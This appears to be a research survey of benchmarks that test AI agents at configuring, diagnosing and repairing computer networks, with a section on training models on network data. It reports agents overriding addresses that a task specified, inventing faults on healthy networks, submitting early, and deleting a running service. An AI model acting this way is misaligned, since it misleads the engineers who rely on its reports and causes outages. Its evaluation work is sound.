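The average share of tests passed is always well above the share of tasks fully solved. Suppose the guest Wi-Fi task from earlier had two tests, one checking that guests can't reach payroll and the other that they can reach the internet. An access list that blocks everything would pass the first test and score 50%, but the guests would be offline. With thinking turned off, deepseek-v4-flash passed 91.4% of tests on average but did not fully solve more than a third of tasks.

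A configuration could pass every test and still leak routes to a neighbour, because the benchmark checks for unwanted behaviour only where the request explicitly forbids it.

The limit of 20 turns also affects the results. The best setting passed 85.2% of tasks, but only 73.1% of its runs ended with a correct submission. In another 12% or so of runs, the network was already right when the turns ran out, but the agent had not submitted. Running out of turns accounts for about three quarters of this setting's failures, so a higher limit might have raised its pass rate. When this agent submitted, it was right about 96% of the time, while qwen3-32B with thinking on was wrong in more than half of its submissions.

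Thinking helped the other three models but lowered the pass rate of deepseek-v4-pro from 85.2% to 73.8%. Liu and colleagues read the runs that ended without any attempt at configuration and repeatedly found that the model had written several actions in one turn, received an error because the harness allowed only one, and then submitted the untouched network. This happened in 7.9% of runs with thinking on and in none with thinking off, so it explains most of the drop. A harness that rejected submissions made before any change would have kept these runs from ending there. The result is therefore weak evidence that reasoning itself makes a strong model worse at networking.

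### Four types of failure

Liu and colleagues sorted the failures into four types. They gave an example of each type but didn't report how many failures it covered. The first type is a lack of knowledge. In one task, the agent had to make RIP announce one large block of addresses in place of several small ones. RIP has a command for this, but the agent used a workaround from BGP and OSPF. The large block never appeared, and the extra commands disturbed other RIP settings that the task required.

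Another type is unproductive hesitation, in which the agent keeps checking without making progress. One agent had to set up BGP sessions between networks. It repeatedly displayed the state of the sessions and the advertised routes but never finished the setup.

Agents sometimes give up after an error or an unexpected result, which is called premature abandonment. In one run on a BGP task, the harness couldn't read the agent's first action, and the agent ended the run on its second turn by making a submission. Other models solved the same task completely, so its difficulty was not the reason.

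The last type is deviation from the specification. One task specified addresses beginning with 192.168 for the links between routers, and the agent replaced them with its own, which began with 10. The new configuration was consistent, but it failed the tests that checked for the original addresses. On a live network, monitoring software and neighbouring equipment would still be set up for the original addresses. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harness should check each command before it runs and block any that would overwrite a value given in the task.

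### NetAgentBench

Twabi and colleagues reported much lower success rates in NetAgentBench, published in April 2026. Agents had up to 100 turns and 30 minutes per run on emulated routers running the open-source software FRRouting. The benchmark has only five tasks: a basic RIP configuration on four routers, two tasks involving OSPF and two involving BGP. In one of the OSPF tasks and one of the BGP tasks, the agent is asked to find and repair a fault.

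| Model | Runs that succeeded | Runs with a meltdown signal | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 38.7% | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30b | 12.0% | 29.3% | 12.8 |
| Llama-3.3 | 6.7% | 21.3% | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5.3% | 24.0% | 6.3 |

GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of runs on the RIP task, 13.3% on the OSPF tasks and 16.7% on the BGP tasks. On OSPF, all four models met about a quarter of the requirements and then began to damage what they had already built.

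By "meltdown", Twabi and colleagues mean that an agent responds to bad results in a way that makes recovery unlikely. Their software reports one if it detects any of five signals:

- **Command loop:** the agent issues the same command at least four times in a row.
- **Destructive spiral:** at least three of five successive commands are destructive.
- **Cognitive stagnation:** after more than 25 turns, the score is still below 0.1 out of 1.
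- **Diagnostic fixation:** the agent takes ten diagnostic steps in a row without changing anything.
- **Premature submission:** the agent submits with a score below 0.30.

GPT-5 had the most meltdowns, mainly destructive spirals, but it also solved the most tasks. Its runs were longer and more ambitious than those of Llama-3.3, which usually stopped before a loop could develop. The signals used to identify meltdowns are imperfect. Two of them depend on a low score, so they partly reflect the fact that the run failed, and a careful engineer looking for a fault might take ten diagnostic steps in a row too.

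NetAgentBench also tests the effect of applying a configuration twice, as automation software often does to correct drift. After a successful run, the benchmark replays all the agent's configuration commands on the finished network and rechecks the requirements. Engineers call a configuration idempotent if applying it again changes nothing.

Twabi and colleagues illustrate the danger with two OSPF commands. The first stops a router from looking for neighbours on any interface, and the second allows it again on one. This is harmless on a new router, but on a working one the first command briefly stops OSPF messages on the interface in use, and the router may lose its neighbour before the second command takes effect. The benchmark's score would not reflect this interruption, because it is based only on the state in which the network settles. A replay also repeats any mistakes that the agent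 later corrected. Replaying the 19-turn run, for example, would make Core block the wrong router again for a while.

Twabi and colleagues state that they ran each of the five tasks 25 times with each of the four models, which would make 500 runs, but they report 300, or 75 per model. The percentages fit 15 runs per task. On that count, GPT-5 would have succeeded in 9 of 15 RIP runs, 4 of 30 OSPF runs and 5 of 30 BGP runs, or 18 of 75 (24%) overall. With only five tasks, a single unusually hard task can change the overall result considerably.

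The gap between GPT-5's 24% and deepseek-v4-pro's 85.2% is weak evidence about which model is better, because the two benchmarks use different tasks, routers and limits. GPT-5 also dates from August 2025, and neither benchmark includes the strongest models of December 2026.

### How errors add up

Long tasks are hard even for an accurate agent. Suppose it completes each step correctly with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the run. The probability that all *t* steps succeed is then *p* to the power *t*, a standard result given in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). At 98% per step, a ten-step run succeeds 0.98¹⁰ = 81.7% of the time.

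Under the same formula, small gains in per-step accuracy allow much longer tasks. Half of all runs still succeed after ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, which is about 34 at 98% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

Agents can also correct errors. Suppose each attempt at a step has a 98% chance of success, and the agent notices 90% of its errors and retries each of those steps once. A step then succeeds with probability 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.99764, and ten steps all succeed about 97.7% of the time. The benefit depends heavily on how many errors the agent notices.

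| Steps | No retries | Half of errors noticed | 90% of errors noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.7% | 90.3% | 97.7% |
| 20 | 66.8% | 81.5% | 95.4% |
| 50 | 36.4% | 59.9% | 88.9% |

This calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no lasting effect. The two rejected commands in the 19-turn run fit that assumption, since the agent noticed them at once and re-entered them correctly. But the command that replaced an earlier rule undid a completed step without producing an error message.

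Steps are often not independent either. If an agent uses a BGP command to configure RIP, it will probably make the same mistake when it retries. In an extreme case, an agent might get every step wrong on 2% of tasks and every step right on the rest. Its accuracy per step would still be 98%, but 98% of ten-step runs would succeed, compared with 81.7% if steps were independent. Retries would not help, because the agent would fail the same tasks again.

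An agent's earlier errors can also cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the models made later, and larger models had the same problem. Thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, so it can protect an agent from its earlier mistakes, even though it led to more malformed actions in NetConfArena.

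*The Horizon Gap* calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model", a baseline for comparison rather than a confirmed law. In one of its examples, a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. An average success rate hides this variation between runs.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring an agent's consistency by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always solves the same 85% of tasks and never solves the others has a consistency of 1, and an operator can avoid giving it the tasks it fails. An agent with an 85% chance of solving each task has a consistency of only 0.49 and could fail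 any of them. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two general benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

NetConfArena ran each task once per setting, so its 85.2% could describe either kind of agent. Its five versions of each template, which differ only in details such as names and addresses, give a partial answer. For the typical setting, more than half of the variation in scores was between versions of the same template. Some of that variation may be randomness in the model's output, which Liu and colleagues could not separate from the effect of the changed details.

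## How often do agents misdiagnose faults or make repairs that break something else?

Every task in NetConfArena included a description of what the network should do. A troubleshooting agent usually starts from a user's complaint instead, and the user may blame the wrong device or describe a problem that does not exist. The agent can miss a real fault or report one that isn't there. Even after a correct diagnosis, its repair may break something that worked before.

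### Tickets about healthy networks

*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle unreliable complaints. It used 200 trouble tickets (helpdesk records of reported problems) written for eight emulated networks of 4 to 32 devices. The network had a real fault in 128 cases and was healthy in the other 72.

Three agents each attempted every ticket three times, with the same 22 diagnostic tools and a limit of 20 turns. One ran on GPT-5 and used ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The other two, unmodified Claude Code and SADE, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. SADE adds written playbooks for particular kinds of fault. GPT-5-mini graded each answer against the true state of the network, giving up to 0.7 points for the diagnosis and up to 0.3 for the explanation.

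| Ticket | Number | State of the network | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80 | Has the fault that the ticket describes | 0.93 |
| Blames the wrong device | 24 | Has a fault on another device | 0.96 |
| Gives the wrong cause | 24 | Has a fault with another cause | 0.91 |
| False | 72 | Healthy | 0.82 |

A misleading ticket did little harm as long as the network had a real fault. A stopped routing process or a missing route leaves evidence, and the agents generally followed that evidence when it contradicted the ticket.

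On healthy networks, agents reported a fault in 105 of the 617 runs that produced an answer (17%). According to the logs, they correctly disproved the complaint but then kept looking until they found a harmless condition to present as the cause. For example, an agent that does not know the policy can mistake a deliberate restriction on traffic between two offices for a fault.

An engineer who trusts such a report may try to repair a healthy device. If 40 of every 100 tickets concerned healthy networks, an error rate of 17% would produce about seven false fault reports. The real share of such tickets can't be estimated from this study because Tseng and colleagues wrote the tickets themselves instead of collecting them from a helpdesk.

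### Vague complaints

Tseng and colleagues also rewrote each of the 72 false tickets in five ways without changing the networks. In one original ticket, users report that their office's gateway, the router address through which the office reaches other networks, drops out for a few seconds at random, and they suspect one interface on a particular router. In one rewrite, an excited user is certain that the router port is failing. In another, the same user is unsure of the cause, and a third also leaves out every name and address.

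| Version of the false ticket | Names and addresses per ticket | Answered runs that reported a fault | Runs without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: technical, suspects a cause | 3.2 | 17% | 5% |
| Non-technical, certain of the cause | 2.1 | 16% | 9% |
| Non-technical, unsure of the cause | 2.1 | 35% | 19% |
| Non-technical, unsure, no names or addresses | 0 | 47% | 22% |
| Apologetic, gives no cause | 1.9 | 31% | 11% |
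| Demanding, gives no cause | 1.9 | 28% | 13% |

Users who were confident but wrong misled the agents no more than the original tickets did. An agent can test a definite claim, such as "this port is failing", and reject it. A vague complaint gives the agent no specific claim to test, so it searches more widely and has more chances to find something odd. Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, had suggested that confident users would be the greater problem.

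Much of the increase came from Claude Code. When the user stopped being certain, its rate of false faults rose from 7% to 51%, while SADE's rose from 20% to 28% and ReAct's from 20% to 32%.

The agents' tools covered only the network, so they could not ask the user which device was affected or when the trouble occurred. A helpdesk form that required this information might prevent many false diagnoses, though FaulT-Bench did not test that. Some complaints would still be hard to rule out. For example, a few successful pings do not prove that a gateway has been stable all day. In such cases, the best answer might be that no fault is visible now and monitoring should continue, but the benchmark requires a yes-or-no verdict on whether something is wrong.

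### Why playbooks led to false alarms

SADE raised false alarms most often on the original tickets, in 24% of its answered runs, compared with 16% for ReAct and 11% for Claude Code. An earlier paper, *SADE* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026), describes how the agent works. It first tests whether all the computers can reach one another. If that reveals no problem, scripts check the network's devices for blocked traffic, missing routes, duplicate hardware addresses and other irregularities. An index then directs the agent to one of 15 playbooks, each of which lists the signs of certain faults and the commands that confirm them. When the signs match, the agent stops and submits its diagnosis.

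SADE's procedure is good at finding hidden faults. In one test, a filter on a single router dropped all BGP messages. All 70 connectivity tests still succeeded because traffic could take other paths, but SADE's scripts found the filter.

On a healthy network, the same procedure gives the agent more chances to find something that looks like a fault. The rule to stop at a match probably makes this worse, because one harmless match can end the investigation. SADE's reports on healthy networks had the best reasoning scores of the three agents, so careless investigation does not explain its false alarms. According to Tseng and colleagues, none of the three agents had a criterion for concluding from evidence that no fault exists.

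The error rates so far leave out runs that ended without an answer. Multiplying them by the share of runs that did answer shows what an operator would receive for every false ticket:

| Agent | False ticket | Correctly found no fault | Reported a fault | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADE | Original | 74% | 24% | 3% |
| SADE | Unsure, no names or addresses | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| Claude Code | Original | 82% | 10% | 8% |
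| Claude Code | Unsure, no names or addresses | 13% | 38% | 49% |
| ReAct | Original | 81% | 15% | 3% |
| ReAct | Unsure, no names or addresses | 51% | 41% | 8% |

Claude Code did slightly better than the other agents on the original tickets but far worse on the vaguest ones. SADE's rate of false alarms was high but fairly steady, so an operator could at least plan for it. Runs that produced no answer made up 9% of the study's 3,960 runs but 23% of its $1,525 cost.

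### Benchmarks that always contain a fault

SADE's developers built and tested it on NIKA, a benchmark from December 2025 in which every network is supposed to have a fault. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) describes 640 incidents covering 54 kinds of problem, from failed links to overloaded servers. The researchers ran each of three models twice on 150 of these incidents. The agents had to detect that something was wrong, locate the faulty component and identify the root cause.

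| Model | Detected a problem | Located it | Identified the root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

A program that always answered "something is wrong" would score 100% for detection on NIKA. The benchmark therefore can't measure over-diagnosis, and nothing in SADE's development rewarded it for recognising a healthy network.

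NIKA shows which real faults are hard to diagnose. GPT-5 located 97% of link failures but only 58% of problems with overloaded or strained resources. In several of those incidents, error counters and dropped packets pointed to a specific cause, but the agent gave only a vague diagnosis such as "transient congestion".

Network size also affected diagnosis. Wang and colleagues compared networks that averaged 11, 27 and 101 nodes. The agents detected problems about equally well at all three sizes but located faults and found root causes less often in larger networks. A failed connection is visible in a network of any size, but a larger network has more devices that could have caused it.

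Some of NIKA's faults may not have been present. While developing SADE, its team found that NIKA's software sometimes failed to install the fault it had recorded, so an agent that correctly found nothing wrong would have lost marks. SADE received the lowest of five grades in 17 of 39 runs from the development set. When the team made sure that each fault was present, all 39 runs received the highest grade. The team could not check all 523 incidents in the final test by hand, so the scores from NIKA are somewhat uncertain. FaulT-Bench avoids this problem by testing each network after inserting a fault.

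### Measuring whether a repair breaks something else

FaulT-Bench also graded the agents' proposed repairs, which averaged 0.95 out of 1 on accurate tickets. But the grader only read the proposals, and nobody carried them out, so a repair that fixed the fault but disconnected another office could have received full marks.

In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) measured how repairs affect the whole network. Their April 2026 benchmark, Cornetto, contains 231 broken configurations for networks of 20 to 754 nodes. They took maps of real networks, generated a working configuration for each, and inserted one to eight faults. In one fault, a router expects the wrong identification number from a BGP neighbour. An average network's configuration has about 16,000 lines, and the faults change less than 1% of them.

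Batfish, which Clarify also uses to analyse configurations, computed how each network would forward traffic before and after the faults. Other software then derived a list of requirements from the healthy version of each network. These specify which addresses each router can and can't reach, which routers the traffic must pass through, and how many paths it is spread across. An average network has about 12,700 requirements.

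The model received a map of the network, the broken configuration and a list of the requirements that no longer held. It had to name the faulty routers, explain the faults and write the edits in a single answer. Batfish then computed how the edited network would behave.

Two scores describe the result. Let *F* be the number of broken requirements that the repair restores, *U* the number that stay broken, and *R* the number of healthy requirements that the repair breaks:

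- Fix score = *F* / (*F* + *U* + *R*)
- Regression score = *R* / (*F* + *U* + *R*)

Suppose faults have broken 20 requirements, and a repair restores 16 of them but breaks 5 others that were being met. Both scores are out of 25, the 20 requirements broken by the faults plus the 5 broken by the repair, so the fix score is 16/25 = 64% and the regression score is 5/25 = 20%. If the repair had restored all 20 but broken the same 5, the scores would be 80% and 20%. Protogeros and colleagues would still count it as a failure, because a full repair must restore every requirement and break none.

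The regression score means little without the fix score, because a model that changes nothing scores 0% on both. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest regression score in the test, 2.0%, but its fix score was only 1.7%.

| Model | Average fix score | Average regression score | Networks fully repaired | Cost per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% | $0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% | $0.04 |
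| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% | $0.18 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% | $0.11 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% | $0.42 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.2% | 5.4% | 17.3% | $0.28 |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% | $0.02 |

The ninth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, had a fix score of 4.5%.

GPT-5.2 fully repaired the most networks, 59 of 231. Claude 4.5 Opus repaired almost as many and had less than half the regression score, so an operator might prefer it despite its lower fix score and higher price. With 231 networks, a 25% success rate has a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the top four models by full repairs.

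Cornetto's requirements come from how the healthy network behaved, not from what an operator wanted, so a repair that sent traffic over a different but acceptable path could count as a regression. The test also checks each network only with all its links working, so a repair could pass and still leave the network without a backup path.

### Large networks and several faults at once

Models did worse on Cornetto as the networks and their configurations grew, which is consistent with the results from NIKA. Larger inputs contain more irrelevant lines, which make the few relevant ones harder to find.

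As the number of simultaneous faults rose, the models identified a much smaller share of them, although the faults they did report were slightly more likely to be real. Protogeros and colleagues suggest that many faults produce many symptoms, which makes it easier to find at least one real fault. The models then often stopped while other faults remained.

Agents made the opposite mistake on healthy networks in FaulT-Bench, where they kept looking for faults after they had disproved the complaint. In both cases, the agents had difficulty deciding when the search was complete. A checklist of broken requirements can help, since the search should continue as long as any requirement remains broken.

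Models that diagnosed faults more accurately tended to have higher fix scores, but in some cases they identified the faults correctly and still failed to write edits that removed them.

### How much of the configuration the model should read

One might expect models to do better if they could read only the faulty files. Protogeros and colleagues tested this by comparing three ways to supply the configuration:

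- **Full context:** the model received all the files. This was possible in 98% of cases, and in the rest the software cut the files to fit.
- **Ideal context:** the model received only the files that the faults had changed. An operator could not do this in practice, because it requires knowing where the faults are.
- **Retrieved context:** the model first chose which files to read.

Models almost always did better with full context than with ideal context. The healthy files often contain information needed for the repair. For example, if router A is configured with the wrong identification number for router B, the error is in A's file, but the correct number is in B's.

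Retrieval, where the model chooses which files to open, helped one of the two models tested with it and harmed the other. GPT-5 mini chose 82.6% of the faulty files, and its fix score was 5.7 percentage points higher than with full context, while its regression score was 2.0 points lower. Gemini 3 Flash chose only 68.1% of the faulty files, and its fix score fell by 4.7 points. A model can't repair a file it hasn't opened, so retrieval saves effort only if it finds nearly all the relevant files.

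### Repairing in a loop

In the main test, a model could not try an edit, see the result and correct it. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026), Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, an overlapping team at ETH Zürich, let models do this on the same 231 configurations. An agent could read files, edit a copy of the configuration and undo its changes, with a limit of 30 steps. In some runs it could also call the verifier to see which requirements its edits had restored or broken.

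| Setup for GPT-5 mini | Fix score | Regression score | Cost per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 33.9% | 13.3% | $0.018 |
| Loop without verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% | $0.091 |
| Loop with verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% | $0.049 |
| Loop with verifier, full information at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% | Not reported |

(Protogeros and colleagues give a slightly lower regression score, 12.8%, for the single answer.)

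The loop made repairs more effective and safer, even without the verifier. Adding the verifier reduced regressions further but lowered the fix score. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the feedback made the model more cautious about editing.

GPT-5 mini did best when it received all the information at the start, perhaps because it could then spend its steps on editing and checking instead of reading files. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, did better when it opened files as needed, with a fix score of 20.0% compared with 14.8% when it received everything at the start.

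The verifier in this experiment checked the same requirements as the final grading, so the agent could see its result before submitting. An operator would need an equally complete list of requirements to get the same benefit. The results are also averages over requirements, so they do not show how many networks the agents fully repaired.

Agents using the loop found about as many real faults as models that gave a single answer, but they reported more faults that did not exist. This fits the pattern in FaulT-Bench, where longer searches gave agents more opportunities to misread something harmless. These false reports matter less for the repair, since a verifier can reject a harmful edit, but they could still mislead an engineer who reads the explanation.

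### Correctness and safety as separate scores

An agent can also cause damage, such as a brief loss of connection, before it reaches a correct result. Cornetto, like NetAgentBench, scores only the final state. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) also checks the network after each step.

NetArena has three kinds of task:

- **Capacity planning:** the agent writes Python code to answer questions about a model of a data centre with 5,493 nodes, or to change it. It might have to add a switch and then calculate the new capacity.
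- **Routing repair:** the agent restores connections in a small emulated network with one router. It issues one command at a time and sees which computers can reach each other after each command.
- **Service policies:** the agent repairs the rules that control which parts of an online shop may communicate. The shop runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines.

Software generates the tasks, so researchers can produce as many as they need, and the answers to new tasks are less likely to be in a model's training data. For a routing task, the software starts with a working network and inserts one or two faults, such as a disabled interface or a wrong route.

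Each run receives separate scores for correctness, safety and latency. Correctness depends on whether the network ends in the required state. Safety depends on whether the agent's actions respect constraints, such as not breaking working connections. Latency is the time or the number of steps the agent needs. In the routing tasks, even a harmless change lowers the safety score if it fails to solve the problem, so a low safety score does not always mean that the agent broke something.

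Zhou and colleagues tested five agents based on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. Average correctness across the tasks was 24%, and no agent reached 60%. Some agents were too aggressive, and one interrupted service by deleting a running part of an online shop. Others often took no action even when a safe repair existed.

Testing agents on many tasks helped reveal such differences. For a success rate *p* measured on *N* tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). At a success rate of 40%, that is 7.8 percentage points with 150 tasks and 2.1 points with 2,000. With 150 service-policy tasks, agents based on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B looked about equally correct and safe. With 2,000 tasks, the GPT-4o agent was clearly less safe. However, the margin of error applies only to tasks from the same generator, and a real network may have faults that the generator never produces.

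GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are probably a poor guide to current models. Froot-NetSys' *NetArena Agentbeats Leaderboard*, the project's page for new submissions, lists no results for newer models. It ranks agents by the average of correctness and safety and uses latency to break ties. An agent that is correct in 90% of tasks and safe in 50% therefore has the same average as one that scores 70% on both. An operator of a live network would probably prefer the second agent, so the separate scores are more useful than the ranking.

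### Why the benchmarks disagree

The best published results range from under 30% to over 90%, partly because they measure different things.

| Benchmark | Best model or agent tested | Task | Size of the networks | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaulT-Bench | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Diagnose a fault from an accurate ticket | 4 to 32 devices | Average score of 0.94 |
| NIKA | GPT-5 | Diagnose a fault without a ticket | About 100 nodes in the largest group | 55.3% of root causes identified |
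| Cornetto | GPT-5.2 | Repair a configuration in a single answer | 20 to 754 nodes | 25.5% fully repaired |
| NetArena | GPT-4o | Plan capacity, repair routes and policies | One router in the routing tasks | Under 60% correct |
| NetConfArena | deepseek-v4-pro | Configure a network in a loop | A few routers | 85.2% fully configured |
| NetAgentBench | GPT-5 | Configure or repair a network in a loop | A few routers | 24.0% successful |

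NetOpsBench, a project that aims to provide a common test environment, likewise attributes the difficulty of comparing agents to differences in networks, faults, tools and scoring. Comparisons that change one factor at a time show how large some of these effects are.

The choice of model makes a large difference. With the same tools and incidents, GPT-5 identified 55.3% of root causes on NIKA, while the smaller GPT-5-mini identified 22.0%. A model's age also matters. On Cornetto, GPT-5.2's fix score was 12 percentage points higher than its predecessor GPT-5.1's, although the share of networks fully repaired rose by less than 3 points. The age of NetArena's models probably accounts for much of its low scores, because its routing networks are tiny compared with Cornetto's and should be easier to repair. None of these benchmarks has published results for the strongest models of December 2026.

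Letting a model edit step by step in a loop also helps. On Cornetto, this raised GPT-5 mini's fix score from 33.9% to 45.2%, about as large a gain as from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and greatly reduced regressions. However, a loop does not guarantee a high score, since agents in NetAgentBench also worked in one and did not score highly.

Larger networks make diagnosis and repair harder, as both NIKA and Cornetto show. The high scores on FaulT-Bench and NetConfArena come from small networks, so they may not carry over to a company with hundreds of routers. Part of the difficulty may be working out which path a packet takes, which both diagnosis and repair require. *RoutingBench* (2026) is the first benchmark to test this skill separately.

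The same agent can score very differently from one test to another. The ReAct agent with GPT-5 identified 55.3% of root causes in NIKA's own test. SADE ran it on a larger set of NIKA incidents and reported a root-cause score of about 0.4 out of 1. The agent scored 0.94 on FaulT-Bench's accurate tickets. FaulT-Bench gave the agent a description of the symptoms, used smaller networks and confirmed that each fault was present. It also awarded partial credit and left unanswered runs out of the average, while SADE counted them as zero.

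Results on Cornetto, like those on NetConfArena, look much better with partial credit than when only complete successes count. GPT-5.2's repairs earned an average fix score of 57.8%, but only 25.5% were full repairs. An engineer who reviews each repair may find a partial one useful as a starting point, but a system that applies repairs automatically should be judged on full repairs, because a single broken requirement could give guests access to payroll.

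## What does training a model on network data fix?

One agent in NetConfArena failed a task because it used a workaround instead of RIP's own command. A verifier can detect such a mistake but can't teach the model the missing command, so developers train models further on network data, such as standards, manuals, configurations and records of solved faults.

### What general models lack

General models learn mainly from public text, but companies rarely publish their configurations, and vendors leave some commands out of their public manuals. The documented commands vary by vendor and software version.

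Mobile-network standards are public but very long. Tavakkoli, Paulk and colleagues (2026) estimate in *OTel* that the 3GPP specifications run to hundreds of thousands of pages. A single specification can have dozens of releases, and answering one question may require several documents from different working groups.

*TeleCom-Bench* (2026) tested telecom theory and product knowledge separately. Eight general models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5, scored about 60–70% on basic theory, but their scores on specific products varied widely.

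### The same task for three vendors

In *A Reproducible Semantic Benchmark for Multivendor DSM-to-CLI Translation*, Menezes, Bitzki and colleagues measured how much the equipment vendor affects how well models write switch commands. They gave five models a structured description of what a switch should do, so the models didn't have to interpret an ambiguous request. The models wrote commands for Cisco, Arista and Huawei equipment. Two of the five tasks set up switch ports, and three gave addresses to virtual interfaces. Each model did each task ten times per vendor, for 750 runs in all, and three smaller LLMs judged the results.

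| Vendor | Correct | Wrong configuration | Technical failure | Judge failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 234 of 250 (93.6%) | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Arista | 231 of 250 (92.4%) | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| Huawei | 190 of 250 (76.0%) | 11 | 33 | 16 |

Success rates differed by up to 17.6 percentage points between vendors but only 5.3 points between tasks. Part of the vendor gap came from a login error rather than from the models' knowledge. The error disabled one of the judges in 17 runs, 16 of them for Huawei. An outage also stopped 50 runs of Claude Opus 4.6, but it affected the three vendors almost equally.

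Most of the remaining gap comes from one model, deepseek-chat. It was correct in every Cisco and Arista run, but on Huawei it produced 16 unusable outputs and 5 wrong configurations. The other four models still did worse on Huawei, getting about 3% of their judged configurations wrong, compared with 0.3% for the other two vendors. For most models, the vendor effect is therefore much smaller than in the totals. A plausible cause is that public text contains fewer examples of Huawei commands, though the benchmark did not test this.

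Of the 12 wrong configurations, 11 left out something the description required. A reviewer can easily miss such an error because every line present may be correct. The judges may have missed some too, since nobody ran the configurations on a device. The judges disagreed more often about Huawei's commands than about the other vendors'.

### Continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Developers first train a general model on a huge collection of text to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. **Continued pretraining** repeats this process with text from one field. After training on enough Huawei manuals, for example, the model should assign a higher probability to commands that Huawei devices accept. This can reduce errors caused by unfamiliar terms and features, but it doesn't directly teach the model to carry out a request.

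**Supervised fine-tuning** uses pairs of requests and good answers. For each pair, the training software calculates a loss, a number that measures how poorly the model predicted the answer:

Loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, earlier tokens)

Here *x* is the request, *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *p* is the probability that the model gave the correct token *yₜ*, given the request and the tokens before it. The software adds up the logarithms for all the tokens, averages the loss over many examples, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce that average.

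Training a model on network data works well for correcting errors of syntax and format, as well as steps that the model tends to omit. It works less well for correcting a single wrong value. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and the model gives 99% probability to 19 of them but only 50% to the correct port number. The average loss is 0.044, the same as if the model had given each token about 96%. The loss weights all tokens equally, even though a wrong port number could disconnect an office.

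### Low-rank adaptation

Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory. **Low-rank adaptation** (LoRA) reduces the cost by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them. Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix *W* with

*W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two much smaller matrices whose product has the same size as *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million parameters. With a rank of 128, *B* has 4,096 rows and 128 columns, and *A* has 128 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 128 × (4,096 + 4,096), or about 1.05 million parameters, 6.25% of the original number. A rank of 8 would need only 0.4%.

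Training with LoRA takes fewer computing resources, but LoRA doesn't supply any knowledge, so the result still depends on the training examples. Because LoRA adds a small, separate set of weights, an operator could keep one set for each vendor or software version.

### Reinforcement learning

In **reinforcement learning**, the model produces its own answers or actions, and software scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This doesn't require a correct sequence of steps to copy, which helps with troubleshooting, where several repairs may work.

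One common version has the model answer each question several times and compares the scores. Each answer's advantage, the measure of how strongly training should encourage it, is

Advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 2 of 8 answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight answers are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. Reinforcement learning works best when the model already succeeds some of the time, so developers often do supervised fine-tuning first.

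For networks, an emulator can provide the reward. It starts a virtual network with a fault, runs each command the model issues, and returns the result. Zhou and colleagues, who developed NetArena, tried this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The reward was −100 for an invalid command, +10 for a valid diagnostic command and +100 for a correct repair. Before training, the model wrote invalid commands such as "try to ping". After training, it wrote valid ones but still solved few problems.

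Training reinforces whatever earns points. Under the listed rewards, ten diagnostic commands earn as much as one repair, so a model could learn to keep running diagnostics without fixing anything. The list also includes no penalty for breaking a working connection.

| Method | Errors it could reduce | Errors likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Unfamiliar terms, features and commands | Failure to follow a request |
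| Supervised fine-tuning | Wrong syntax or format, omitted steps | Mistakes in situations the examples don't cover |
| Reinforcement learning | Poor choice of actions, poor recovery from errors, stopping too early | Harm that the reward doesn't measure |

None of these methods tells a model which address block an operator's payroll servers use today.

### Do specialised models still beat general ones?

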